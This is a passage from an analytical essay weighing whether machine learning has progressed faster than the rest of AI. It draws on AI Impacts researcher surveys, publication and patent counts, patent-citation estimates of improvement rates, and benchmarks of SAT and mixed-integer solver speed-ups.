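So the gap between veterans and newcomers in 2016 could be a sign that machine learning had recently sped up. AI Impacts considers this explanation, and also the possibility that newcomers overrate what their field has achieved. A later result makes general pessimism among veterans a less likely cause. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that years in the field had no significant effect on direct forecasts of human-level AI in a 2023 survey, whereas veterans who were more pessimistic in general should have given later dates.

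The answers about acceleration allow a more direct comparison between the surveys. Two thirds of the machine learning researchers thought their area had sped up, compared with four of the nine people (44%) who told Hanson about pace. This difference is consistent with machine learning accelerating faster than AI as a whole. But even if Hanson had picked his nine at random, four out of nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 14% and 79%. Several of the nine also worked in areas that use machine learning, so they don't represent the rest of AI well.

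### Straight lines and exponential growth

Critics of Hanson's extrapolation object that it assumes linear progress even though the inputs grow exponentially. For example, $1,000 growing by 10% a year takes about 48 years to reach $100,000, a tenth of the way to $1 million. A linear extrapolation would predict about 480 years to reach $1 million, but it takes only about 73.

The objection has force because computing power has grown in much the same way. If it doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in twenty. If an expert says that a field covered 5% of the distance in that time, that progress took a thousandfold increase in computing power. At the same rate, the remaining 95% would take 380 years and nineteen more such increases, or a factor of 10⁵⁷. The critics consider this absurd, since evolution produced human intelligence with far less computation than that. They conclude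 that the percentages must rise faster as computing power accumulates.

This is a good argument against the 380-year figure, but it assumes that computation is the main obstacle. If progress in AI depends on ideas that more hardware can't supply, the remaining distance could stay large whatever happens to computing power.

Machine learning researchers give the critics some support. In the 2016 survey, AI Impacts told them that computing hardware had become 20 times cheaper over ten years and asked how much less AI progress there would have been if it had become only 5 times cheaper. The median answer was 50% less. When asked the same about halving researcher effort, the median answer was 30% less. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports medians of 60% and 25% for the same two questions.

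The four positions disagree partly over whether computation or people better explain recent progress, and these answers favour computation. They are rough impressions, though. Grace and colleagues found so many answers of exactly 0% or 100% in 2023 that they suspected some people had misunderstood the questions. The respondents were also machine learning researchers judging AI as a whole, and researchers who work on solvers might have valued extra hardware less.

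Some of the 67% may have been describing steady exponential growth. At 40% a year, the second half of a five-year career adds about 2.3 times as many points as the first, so a researcher who counts points will choose the second half. AI Impacts let respondents choose the scale, and the previous question, about the fraction of a distance covered, encouraged them to count points.

### Memory and the choice of field

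People remember last year's results more easily than those of a decade ago, and old results tend to look small once everybody takes them for granted. Researchers also spend their first years in an area learning what it has already achieved, and may hardly notice what is new. These effects make progress look faster in the second half of a career.

The surveys also reach an unrepresentative group of researchers. Researchers often leave stalled areas for ones that are growing quickly, and someone who gave up on a stagnant subfield is less likely to publish at the conferences from which AI Impacts recruits. A field could then appear to be accelerating partly because the researchers disappointed by its progress had left.

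These biases cannot be overwhelming, since five of the nine people who told Hanson about pace saw no acceleration and two saw a slowdown, even though they were recalling twenty years. But nobody knows how large the biases are. Poor memory should distort a planning researcher's answer about as much as a machine learning researcher's, so comparing the two would cancel much of the error. The 2016 survey has no such comparison group, so its 67% might be high because machine learning was speeding up or because most scientists in any field would give that answer.

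### Later surveys

AI Impacts repeated the question about the two halves of a career in 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues report the results of all three rounds:

| Survey | Second half faster | First half faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 67% | 10% |
| 2022 | 56% | 18% |
| 2023 | 60% | 17% |

A majority of researchers reported acceleration each time, but the share did not grow. The drop between 2016 and 2022 may be partly noise, because a sample of about 110 people has a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points.

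Respondents had worked in their area for a median of only five years, so a typical answer compares one period of two and a half years with the next. A single breakthrough could determine the answer over periods this short. Defenders of steady growth would expect a breakthrough to cause a one-time jump, with progress then continuing at its earlier rate. To a researcher with five years in the area, that jump would look like acceleration if it came late in those years and like deceleration if it came early.

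Straight-line extrapolation gives a stronger hint that something changed. In 2016, it put the median researcher's area 40 years from human level. (The 36 years in the reanalysis count from 2020.) At the same rate of progress, the figure should have fallen to about 33 by 2023, but Grace and colleagues report 19. The formula they describe does not subtract the years people have already worked, and subtracting them would make the remaining time even shorter. However, the 2023 respondents were different people from a wider range of venues, so the drop does not measure progress in a fixed set of areas.

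The 2023 AI Impacts survey is more useful than the 2016 and 2022 rounds for comparing machine learning with the rest of AI because it covered a wider range of venues. The earlier rounds covered authors from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. For 2023, AI Impacts also invited authors from ICLR, another machine learning conference; the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*; and AAAI and IJCAI, two general AI conferences that publish work on planning, search and constraints. 2,778 people took part, though each saw only some of the questions.

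Grace and colleagues found that people from the added venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. But they compared forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones, and a planning researcher and a neural network specialist could agree on all of those while seeing very different trends in their own work. Many authors at the general conferences also work on machine learning, as AAAI's recent proceedings suggest. It would be better to sort respondents by the area they named than by where they published. The anonymised data are public, so anyone could try this if the files include those answers.

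The next round followed in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the analysis covers 1,580 researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, five years earlier than respondents to the 2023 survey had expected. Portfolio adds that researchers at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

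Researchers may forecast an earlier date because AI advanced faster than they had expected, even at a constant rate, or because they now think the goal is closer than it looked. An earlier forecast is therefore not a report of acceleration. It also concerns the arrival of one very general ability, without separating the methods that might produce it. The question about neural networks in AAAI's 2025 survey also asked for a forecast, so the answers are not reports of acceleration either.

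Small differences between forecasts also deserve caution because estimates depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked half the participants for the probability of human-level AI by certain years and the other half for the year at which it would reach certain probabilities. The first version put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. If wording alone can double an estimate, the gap between 32 and 44 years in the 2016 reanalysis is weak evidence of a real difference.

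### A survey that could compare the two sides

Testing the claim would require asking the same question of machine learning researchers and people who work in the rest of AI. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) is a partial precedent for the sampling. It describes a survey of randomly chosen participants at ICML, IJCAI and a joint conference on human-level AI, which included a workshop on neural-symbolic learning. The survey received 119 complete responses from the first two conferences and 45 from the third. A survey to test the claim would also need to recruit at the specialist conferences on planning, SAT and constraint programming.

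The researchers would then match respondents by length of career. For each planning specialist with twelve years in the field, the sample would include a machine learning researcher with about twelve. Without this step, a machine learning sample full of newcomers would produce shorter estimated times to human level because newcomers have seen only recent progress. But the same sample could understate acceleration. In the example above, the veteran saw the field speed up, while the newcomer arrived after the change and did not.

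The questions would also need to change. They would cover fixed periods, such as 2014–2019 and 2020–2025, so that everyone judged the same years. Following Hanson's rule, respondents would judge their area as researchers saw it in 2014. They would estimate the factor by which the best systems had improved in each period, on their own field's measure, instead of the distance to human level. A solver researcher might answer that running times fell by a factor of 4 in the first period and 6 in the second. Such an answer distinguishes acceleration from steady exponential growth, and it still makes sense for a field that passed human level long ago.

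If 67% of machine learning researchers and 50% of the others would say that progress sped up at all, a survey would need about 130 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the 2023 survey's 15% response rate, that means inviting nearly 900 people from each group. Measuring how much more progress sped up in one group than in the other would probably take a larger sample, because people's estimates of the speedup would vary widely.

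Surveying the same people repeatedly would reduce the dependence on memory. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) did this on a small scale, resurveying people from the 2016 survey three years later and obtaining 49 matched pairs of responses. AI Impacts also contacted earlier participants again in 2022. With the right questions, such a panel would make it possible to compare a planning researcher's view of the field in one year with the same person's view several years later.

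Answers from researchers who have worked in both machine learning and other areas of AI would be especially useful, since a person's general optimism would affect their view of both. Kautz came closest to making this comparison. He told Hanson that language research had sped up in the previous five years and that constraint satisfaction had gone from human to superhuman level over twenty years, but Hanson did not report in his post whether Kautz thought constraint satisfaction was also speeding up.

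## What papers and patents can and cannot show

Databases hold decades of dated papers and patents from machine learning and the rest of AI, and several teams have used them to trace how the field has changed. These records are good evidence of where researchers put their effort, so they can help estimate w, ML's share of AI, and how quickly that share is changing. The claim also depends on rates of progress, which counts of papers and patents don't directly measure. One team has tried to estimate those rates from how patents cite each other.

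### Seventy years of neural networks and symbolic AI

In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) followed the rivalry between the connectionist school of AI, which builds neural networks, and the symbolic school. In February 2018 they searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications from all fields, for terms typical of each school. Connectionist terms such as "perceptron", "deep learning" and "convolutional neural network" returned 106,278 publications. Symbolic terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover" and "knowledge representation" returned 65,522.

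For each period from 1935 to 2005, the ratio is the number of cited publications in the connectionist set divided by the number in the symbolic set. Because it counts cited publications, it measures academic influence more than output. It also cancels out the growth of science in general.

Neural networks were ahead in the early years, when they were part of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines. Symbolic AI gradually overtook them from the early 1960s and led for about three decades. Neural networks became clearly dominant again in the mid-1990s.

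That last date suggests that the ratio doesn't track progress well. Neural networks took the lead in the literature more than fifteen years before their most famous win, in a 2012 computer vision contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A vision researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed recalled that the winning deep neural network had an error rate of about 17%, against 27% to 28% for its best three rivals. Cardon and colleagues don't treat the ratio as a record of progress either. They attribute the change to a long controversy in which researchers redefined what their machines were for, and they explicitly reject the explanation that one scientific model proved more valid than the other.

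The two sets also fit the claim poorly. The connectionist search has no terms for machine learning without neural networks, such as decision trees. The symbolic search has no terms for SAT or constraint solving, so it would catch a paper on the solvers Vardi admires only if the paper also mentioned something like theorem proving. The symbolic search does include Lisp and Prolog, programming languages popular in AI in the 1980s. When researchers switched to other languages, their papers would have stopped matching those terms even if their symbolic work stayed the same.

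### The search terms decide what counts

Searching for AI by name works even less well. Cardon and colleagues found only 27,656 publications that used the phrase "artificial intelligence". Even if all of them were in the connectionist set, 78,622 publications in that set, or 74%, would lack the phrase. By the same reasoning, at least 58% of the symbolic set lacked it.

In *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research*, Liu, Shapira and Yue (2021) built a search meant to be neither too narrow nor too broad. They started with the same phrase and found 24,807 records, but many of these applied AI in industry without developing it. They kept only the records in eight computing categories, then removed 818 more papers on applications by hand, which left 8,604. To catch AI papers that didn't use the phrase, they added 32,640 records from 19 specialist journals. They collected the most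 frequent keywords from both groups, kept the relevant ones and combined them with the database's own AI category. They then compared the result with three earlier search strategies on a common set of articles.

Even this careful procedure favours machine learning. Five of the 19 journals, including *Machine Learning* and *Neurocomputing*, are evidently about machine learning or neural networks. One is about expert systems, and none specialises in automated reasoning, planning or constraint solving. Solver researchers do publish in general journals on the list, such as *Artificial Intelligence*, but their terms had fewer chances to appear often enough to be kept.

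Two reasonable lists of AI terms can have little in common. Hajkowicz, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence adoption in the physical sciences, natural sciences, life sciences*, used 214 AI phrases from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and compared them with Liu and colleagues' terms. Only 25 phrases had an exact match, 76 had a possible match, and 113 had none. Hajkowicz and colleagues attribute the difference to the OECD's more detailed coverage of subfields such as pattern recognition and computer vision. Since those subfields now rely heavily on machine learning, the OECD list would probably give machine learning a larger share of AI.

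The definition of AI affects whether AI research appears to be accelerating. Hajkowicz and colleagues found 3.1 million AI-related publications from 1960 to 2021. The number grew by an average of 26% a year in the last five years of that period, compared with 17% a year before that, which looks like a clear acceleration.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counts AI papers within computer science. Its total rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, an average of 8.8% a year, but grew only 6.3% in the final year. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) reports that AI publications grow at a roughly constant rate of about 7% a year, doubling every ten years.

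These studies cover different years and use different databases, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Hajkowicz and colleagues also count publications by people in other fields who use AI as a tool. In dentistry, for example, AI's share of publications rose 1.9-fold between 2020 and 2021. Such a rise is evidence that dentists are adopting AI, which could happen years after the methods improved.

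### Where the researchers went

In Stanford HAI's 2024 data, 195,890 papers have the topic label "machine learning", 20,590 have "knowledge based systems" and 11,500 have "logic and reasoning". The report gives machine learning's share as 37%, but this is its share of the roughly 529,000 labels for the ten topics in the report's chart. One paper can have several labels, and 76% of the roughly 258,000 papers have the machine learning label.

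The 76% figure is the more useful of the two for estimating w in the part-and-whole calculation. It is probably somewhat too high, because some of those papers also belong to the rest of AI. For example, a paper that uses a neural network to guide a theorem prover might have both labels.

The imbalance looks very different depending on what someone counts:

| Measure | ML side | Rest of AI | Ratio |
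|---|---|---|---|
| Publications found by Cardon and colleagues in 2018 | 106,278 on neural networks | 65,522 on symbolic AI | 1.6 to 1 |
| AI papers in 2024, from Stanford HAI | 195,890 on machine learning | 20,590 on knowledge-based systems | 9.5 to 1 |
| AI papers in 2024, from Stanford HAI | 195,890 on machine learning | 11,500 on logic and reasoning | 17 to 1 |
| Conference attendance in 2025, from Stanford HAI | 26,380 at NeurIPS | 270 at ICAPS, on planning | 98 to 1 |

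The 98-to-1 ratio exaggerates the gap because planning researchers also attend general conferences such as AAAI and IJCAI. The 1.6-to-1 ratio understates today's gap because it includes papers from decades when symbolic AI dominated. But all four ratios show machine learning ahead, and together with the conference programmes they leave little doubt that most AI researchers now work on machine learning.

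Companies are part of the explanation. According to *A narrowing of AI research?*, the range of topics in AI research had stopped widening by 2020, and research involving companies was less varied but more influential than academic research. Company researchers tended to specialise in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computation, and did less work on other AI methods. A company that already owns the data and computers has good reason to choose such methods, whether or not their progress is accelerating.

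*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports separate results for "AI" and "ML", but it does not compare the progress of machine learning with that of AI as a whole. The study analyses 106,622 papers from leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, and treats AI as one of five subfields, alongside machine learning, computer vision, language processing, and web search and information retrieval. Its "AI" results therefore don't cover the whole field. They don't separate the rest of AI from machine learning either, because the study sorts papers by conference and the general AI conferences publish plenty of machine learning. It also measures citations, collaboration and authorship rather than the rate of technical progress.

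### Effort, fashion and new names

A field can publish more papers without progressing faster, because the number of papers depends on how many researchers it has and how many papers each of them writes. Suppose 1,000 researchers write two papers each a year and together cut the error rate on some task by 20% a year. The field then grows to 4,000 people, who write 8,000 papers a year instead of 2,000, but the remaining problems are harder and the error rate still falls by 20% a year. A small solver team, meanwhile, might double the speed of its program and describe the work in a single paper.

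The number of papers can also keep rising after progress has returned to its normal pace. A breakthrough attracts students, who take several years to finish their doctorates and then train students of their own. If ML had made a single jump in 2012, its publication count could have kept accelerating for much of the decade. People who believe in steady growth would expect roughly this pattern, so a steep publication curve doesn't refute their view.

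Researchers can raise the count of machine learning papers by renaming their work without changing it. For example, a group might publish 300 papers a year that use statistical regression to make predictions. In 2010, 100 of these papers mention machine learning and the rest call the work statistics. By 2020, all 300 mention machine learning. A keyword search would show the group's ML research tripling, or growing by almost 12% a year. If most of the renaming took place in the last three years, the curve would be almost flat at first and then rise steeply, which would look like acceleration.

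Relabelling has a stronger effect when papers move from the rest of AI to ML. If each side has 300 papers and 100 planning papers are relabelled as machine learning, ML has 400 and the rest has 200. The ratio of ML papers to other AI papers doubles, although only a sixth of the papers changed label. Some of those papers may describe planners with an added learned component, in which case the new label is fair. But a keyword search can't distinguish them from papers that mention machine learning because it was fashionable, and none of the counts above corrects for this.

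### Counting patents

Patent citations are less likely than paper citations to be a courtesy to colleagues, because the law requires applicants to cite the earlier inventions that theirs builds on. Patent counts, however, have the same problems as paper counts.

Definitions vary widely here as well. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Releases Benchmark Study on the Artificial Intelligence Patent Landscape* (2020) describes a study by the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). The study found that yearly AI patent applications rose from 30,000 in 2002 to over 60,000 in 2018, an average increase of about 4.4% a year. Of the inventors who received patents in 2018, 25% had used AI in them, up from 1% in 1976. A definition that covers a quarter of that year's patent recipients must include many people who would not call themselves AI researchers.

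The preprint *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022), which Hotte, Tarannum and Verendel (2026) later published in a journal, compares four ways of identifying AI patents. It measures improvements in AI by the yearly growth in the number of patents and by changes in their share of all patents. If every patent were an equal step forward, however, the number of patents in a year would be the pace of progress, and growth in that number would be acceleration, not improvement. Patent growth of 4.4% could therefore mean that AI improved by 4.4% or that its progress sped up by 4.4%, depending on what each patent contributes.

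Some patents also represent much more progress than others. In *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network*, Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee (2024) report that wind turbines have more patents than magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), 2,493 against 1,769, but MRI has improved much faster. They therefore estimate progress from how patents cite one another.

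### From citations to a rate of improvement

Rezazadegan and colleagues start from the assumption that a technology's performance q grows exponentially:

q(t) = q₀·exp(k·(t − t₀))

Here q₀ is performance in the starting year t₀, and k is the technological improvement rate. At k = 0.69, performance doubles every year, because exp(0.69) is about 2. The rate k measures progress on a logarithmic scale, which the comparison between ML and the rest of AI requires.

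Engineers can estimate k directly if they agree on what to measure, such as how much data a wireless link transmits per second. AI has no such general measure, so Rezazadegan and colleagues estimate k indirectly. They use earlier work by Triulzi and colleagues, who found that technologies improve faster when their patents are central to the flow of inventions.

Their first task was to find the AI patents among more than six million US patents, using data up to September 2020. They tried a scheme from the World Intellectual Property Organization, but many of the most central patents it found had little to do with the subdomain in question. They switched to stricter OECD rules. A patent qualified if it belonged to certain AI classes, if it combined a broader class with an AI keyword, or if it contained three AI keywords. They searched only the abstracts and the legal claims, because many patents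 mentioned AI methods in their background sections without using them. (This is the patent version of the labelling problem.)

The search found 19,978 patents, over 87% of which the USPTO's method also classifies as AI. But by the USPTO's broader definition, applicants filed about three times that many AI applications in 2018 alone.

The next step measures centrality. Citations link patents into chains, in which each patent builds on an earlier one. A patent's raw centrality is the number of chains that run through it, which equals the number of paths leading into it multiplied by the number leading out. For example, if a patent builds on two earlier patents, three later ones build on it, and the chains stop there, its raw centrality is six.

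Raw path counts would favour older patents and fields where inventors cite heavily. To correct for this, the method compares the real network with 1,000 shuffled copies. Each copy keeps the number of citations between patent classes and years but changes which patents they connect. A patent scores well if more paths run through it in the real network than in the shuffled ones, after allowing for how much the shuffled results vary. The method then ranks each patent against all patents from the same year and gives it a score between 0 and 1, so a patent with a score of 0.7 ranks above 70% of that year's patents.

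New patents have had little time to attract citations, so Rezazadegan and colleagues give each AI patent the average score of the patents it cites. This score has the practical advantage of never changing. It depends on the inventions the patent drew on, regardless of how other inventors later used it.

The last step converts the scores for a whole subdomain into a rate:

K = exp(6.22μ − 4.97) · exp(σ²/2)

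K is the estimate of k, μ is the subdomain's mean centrality and σ is the standard deviation. For μ = 0.7 and σ = 0.2, the first factor is about 0.54 and the second about 1.02, so K is about 0.55. Performance would then grow by a factor of exp(0.55), or about 1.7, each year. μ determines nearly all of the result. Triulzi and colleagues chose the constants by fitting the formula to 30 technologies whose improvement rates they already knew.

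*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) applies a closely related method to the whole US patent system. It divides the system into 1,757 technologies and estimates annual improvement rates from 1.9% for hair removal and wrinkle treatments to 228.8% for a kind of network management software. Most of the fastest-improving technologies are software, and the number of patents in a technology has little relation to its estimated rate.

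### Symbolic AI keeps up, on paper

The table gives some of the rates that Rezazadegan and colleagues report. The last column converts K into the factor by which performance would grow each year.

| Subdomain | Side | K | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language generation | Mostly ML | 1.96 | 7.1 |
| Rule-based machine learning | ML | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| Multi-task learning | ML | 0.86 | 2.4 |
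| Knowledge representation | Rest of AI | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Logic programming | Rest of AI | 0.73 | 2.1 |
| Meta-learning | ML | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Semi-supervised learning | ML | 0.65 | 1.9 |
| Computer vision | Mostly ML | 0.47 | 1.6 |

Rule-based machine learning counts as ML because a program finds the rules in data. Multi-task learning trains one system on several problems at once, and meta-learning uses experience from earlier problems to improve how a system learns. Logic programming, one of the oldest AI methods, falls between these two in the table.

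Rezazadegan and colleagues place neural networks and deep learning below the average for AI's technical subdomains, a result they call perhaps their most striking. Neural networks have many more patents than rule-based machine learning, but a smaller fraction of them is highly central.

If these estimates are right, they count against the view that machine learning is improving faster than AI as a whole. Rezazadegan and colleagues suggest that deep learning may run into a shortage of computation. They cite research which found that improving a deep learning model's performance by a factor of n takes about n⁹ times as much computation in practice, so doubling performance would take about 512 times as much. They also recommend that deep learning researchers borrow from faster-improving subdomains.

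The results for applications complicate this picture. Text generation has by far the highest rate in the table, and its recent successes came from deep learning. Rezazadegan and colleagues explain that they assessed deep learning as a theoretical subdomain and assigned its applications to fields such as language and vision. That is a fair way to organise patents, but a reader who wants to know how fast ML is improving would want to credit improvements in text generation to the methods that produced them.

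### How much the estimates can bear

Small differences in centrality produce large differences in the estimated rate. Raising mean centrality, μ, by 0.1 multiplies the rate, K, by exp(0.622), or about 1.86. Rule-based machine learning has a rate of 0.92 and logic programming 0.73. If their standard deviations are similar, a difference in mean centrality of just 0.037, on a scale from 0 to 1, is enough to produce this seemingly large gap. A slightly different keyword list could easily move a small group of patents that far.

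Triulzi and colleagues tested the method for every year from 1975 to 2015 by repeatedly choosing 15 of the 30 technologies at random, fitting the relationship to those and using it to predict the other 15. Centrality was the most reliable predictor they tried, and the formula's constants stayed fairly stable over time.

In the final fit, centrality explained 63% of the variation in improvement rates (R² = 0.63), which leaves a typical error about 61% as large as the spread in rates across technologies. The fit can separate a very fast technology from a very slow one, but it gives little confidence in the order of two AI subdomains with similar rates.

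AI was also not one of the 30 technologies. Rezazadegan and colleagues estimate that AI as a whole would rank second among them, behind optical telecommunications. Its fastest subdomains are therefore probably near or beyond the top of the range on which the formula has been tested.

The estimated rates also look doubtful. At K = 0.73, logic programming would become about 1,500 times better in ten years, while computer vision, at 0.47, would become about 110 times better. No performance record for logic programming confirms anything like the first figure, and few people who watched both fields in the 2010s would have said that logic programming was improving faster.

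Patent-based measures may underrate deep learning in particular. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, was never patented, and companies have released important tools such as PyTorch as open-source software. Rezazadegan and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and say that their results apply to industrial AI. The gaps matter more than usual because a patent's score depends on the patents it cites, so a neural network patent that draws mainly on papers and open-source software gets no credit for those sources.

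Many SAT solvers are free software too, so some work in the rest of AI also goes uncounted. The subdomains that Rezazadegan and colleagues discuss do not include SAT or constraint solving, so logic programming and knowledge representation have to serve as proxies, although Vardi's case for the rest of AI depends mainly on solvers.

The recent boom in text generation is the best support for the estimates, and Rezazadegan and colleagues cite it as validation. It would be stronger support if they had published the prediction before the boom. They also attribute deep learning's low score to an obstacle it might meet in the future, so they treat a boom as evidence for text generation's high score but not as evidence against deep learning's low one.

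### One rate for the whole period

Even perfect estimates of K would not show whether progress is accelerating. The equation for q assumes that k is constant, and the calculation averages over patents from many years, so each subdomain gets one rate. If deep learning improved by 20% a year until 2012 and by 80% afterwards, the method would return a single number. The method can compare g(ML) with g(rest), but both g'(ML) and g'(rest) are zero by assumption. The formula also can't return a negative rate, so a subdomain that was getting worse would still appear to improve.

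Rezazadegan and colleagues also treat the improvement rate as a built-in property of a technology, so extra spending can't raise a low rate. Many people who think ML has accelerated attribute this to growing budgets for computation. The method rules out this explanation before the researchers look at any data on AI.

Someone could adapt the method by dividing the patents into periods and estimating the rate K for each. If ML's mean centrality rose from 0.6 to 0.7 between two periods, its estimated rate would rise by about 86%. But each patent's score is a rank among patents from the same year, so the average over all patents is always about 0.5, and no score would change if every technology sped up together. The adapted method could therefore show ML gaining on the rest of AI, but not whether either was speeding up in absolute terms.

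It would also need newer data, since 2020 was before most of the boom in large language models. *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update* (Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues, 2025) extends the USPTO's data to the end of 2023 and changes the method for identifying AI patents. Anyone using the update to look for acceleration would have to apply the new method to the older patents too, or a change in the definition could look like a change in the pace of invention.

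## Efficiency gains in solvers and in machine learning

Researchers can directly measure how fast solvers and some neural networks improve, whereas patent citations give only an indirect estimate. They run an old method and a new one on the same task and compare how much computation each needs. If the new method needs half as much, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Running both on the same hardware excludes gains from faster chips.

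Studies cover different numbers of years, so their total gains must be converted to yearly rates to compare them. If efficiency rises by a factor F over n years, the average yearly factor is F^(1/n). A 50-fold gain in 20 years is a yearly factor of 1.22, or 22% a year, and a 44-fold gain in seven years is a factor of 1.72, or 72% a year. If efficiency doubles every d months, the yearly factor is 2^(12/d). Some researchers report time saved instead, which makes the same progress look smaller, since a program that takes 50% less time is 100% faster.

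### How a solver spends its time

A SAT solver looks for values that make a formula true, and much of its work goes into guesses that end in contradictions. Newer solvers save computation by simplifying the formula before and during the search, choosing better variables to guess, and discarding learned conditions that no longer help.

A mixed-integer optimiser looks for the best plan that meets a list of conditions when some of the quantities must be whole numbers. Suppose a company has to move 50 tonnes in trucks that carry 20 tonnes each. The optimiser first ignores the whole-number rule. This leaves a linear program, which is much easier to solve, and the answer is 2.5 trucks. The optimiser then splits the problem into one version with at most 2 trucks and another with at least 3, and solves each.

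With thousands of quantities, these splits form an enormous tree. The optimiser abandons any branch that can't beat the best whole-number plan it has found so far. It can also add "cutting planes", conditions that rule out fractional answers but no whole-number ones. In the example, adding "at least 3 trucks" at the start would make the split unnecessary. Mixed-integer optimisation comes from operations research, but it belongs with constraint solving because it searches for an arrangement that meets every condition.

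### Two decades of SAT solvers

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) compares the best solving times for 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive SAT competitions, using results from 2007, 2009 and 2011. The average problem took 75% as long to solve in 2009 as in 2007, a gain in speed of about 15% a year. From 2009 to 2011, the figure was 41%, or about 56% a year.

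This looks like acceleration, but the second figure is based on only 51 problems, and the organisers changed the computers in 2011. Grace thinks the hardware probably can't explain the whole difference. Solvers also improved more on hard problems than on easy ones, and hard problems made up a larger part of the second group. But the rate rose within each level of difficulty too, so the mix of problems doesn't fully explain the difference either. Still, two two-year periods are weak evidence of a trend. Grace summarises SAT progress as 5–15% a year, below the 19% yearly cut in solving time she calculates for these problems over the whole period.

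Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, covered a longer period with a contest between two teams. One team ran old solvers on a computer from 2019, and the other ran new solvers on a computer from 1999. Each solver attempted 200 problems, with 15 minutes for each. The table shows how many problems each solver solved, including in runs outside the contest.

| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
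|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, and the old solvers on the new computer solved 80. When each team could use its best solver for each problem, both solved 124. So two decades of better algorithms helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

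The number of problems solved doesn't convert directly into a yearly rate, but the difference in hardware speed allows a rough estimate. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, ran the same optimisation code on a Pentium III and on a recent processor, and found the recent one about 20 times faster. If the computers in the SAT contest differed in speed by a factor of 20 to 40, an equal gain from algorithms over 20 years would be about 16–20% a year.

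That estimate is loose because programs benefit unequally from new hardware. Grasp solved only three more problems on the 2019 computer, while siege solved 56 more. MapleSat19 won the 2019 SAT Race, yet on the old machine it solved the fewest problems of the three new solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern computers. Some apparent algorithmic progress therefore depends on the hardware of its time.

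SAT researchers disagree about how much solvers have improved since the early 2000s. According to a talk by Biere (2023), Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva claim that there has been "No major performance breakthrough" in close to two decades. Biere responds that solvers "are getting faster and faster". To support this, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The SAT Museum*, reran past competition winners on the same hardware and the same 400 problems from 2022.

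The chart in Biere (2024) lists the winners in nearly chronological order. If the list runs from best to worst, as it appears to, every winner since 2011 beat the previous one except the 2022 winner, which ranked just behind the 2021 winner. Both sides can be right about this record, because small gains every year add up to much faster solvers without any one breakthrough and without acceleration.

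### Optimisers since the 1990s

Koch and colleagues compared the best solvers from around 2001 with the best from 2020 on the same modern computer. For each problem, they used the fastest solver from each generation, so one weak program couldn't distort the result. On problems that both generations could solve within 24 hours, better algorithms had made mixed-integer optimisation about 50 times faster (22% a year) and linear programming about 9 times faster (12% a year). Better hardware contributed another factor of 20.

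Speed-ups on individual problems vary enormously around the averages. One problem took the old code on an old computer more than 32 hours and 28,354 branches of the search tree, but the new code on a new computer solved it in 2.7 seconds with a single branch. On another problem, where the tree shrank by only about 60%, the same change of code and computer made solving 57 times faster.

Earlier studies that Koch and colleagues review compared versions of CPLEX, a commercial optimiser, and give some idea of the trend. On mixed-integer problems, the 2002 version was about 12 times as fast as the 1997 version, or 64% a year. The 2012 version was only 4.7 times as fast as the 2002 version, or 17% a year. For linear programs, the gain was 2.3-fold from 1997 to 2001, or 23% a year, compared with 12% a year over the following two decades.

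Progress therefore seems to have slowed after about 2002. One unusually good release probably explains much of the earlier speed. A chart by Robert Bixby, who worked on CPLEX and later ran the rival company Gurobi, shows an almost tenfold gain between two consecutive versions. According to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), the newer version introduced cutting planes and several supporting features. The chart's label, "Mining Theoretical Backlog", suggests that the programmers were using ideas mathematicians had already worked out, so slower progress would be expected once those ideas ran out.

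These studies cannot be reliably combined to measure progress after 2012. The 4.7-fold speedup from 2001 to 2012 is for CPLEX alone, while the 50-fold speedup from 2001 to 2020 is for the best of several solvers on a different set of problems, some of them using eight processor cores. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a factor of 10.6 in eight years, or 34% a year, which would mean the field was speeding up again, but the differences between the studies could account for all of the apparent acceleration.

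Other estimates are much larger. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) reports a 780,000-fold solver speed-up between 1991 and 2015, excluding hardware gains, or 76% a year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by the OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown, replots Bixby's data, which show solver speed doubling every 13 months for 21 years, or 90% a year. Hernandez and Brown warn that Bixby had a commercial interest in showing rapid progress.

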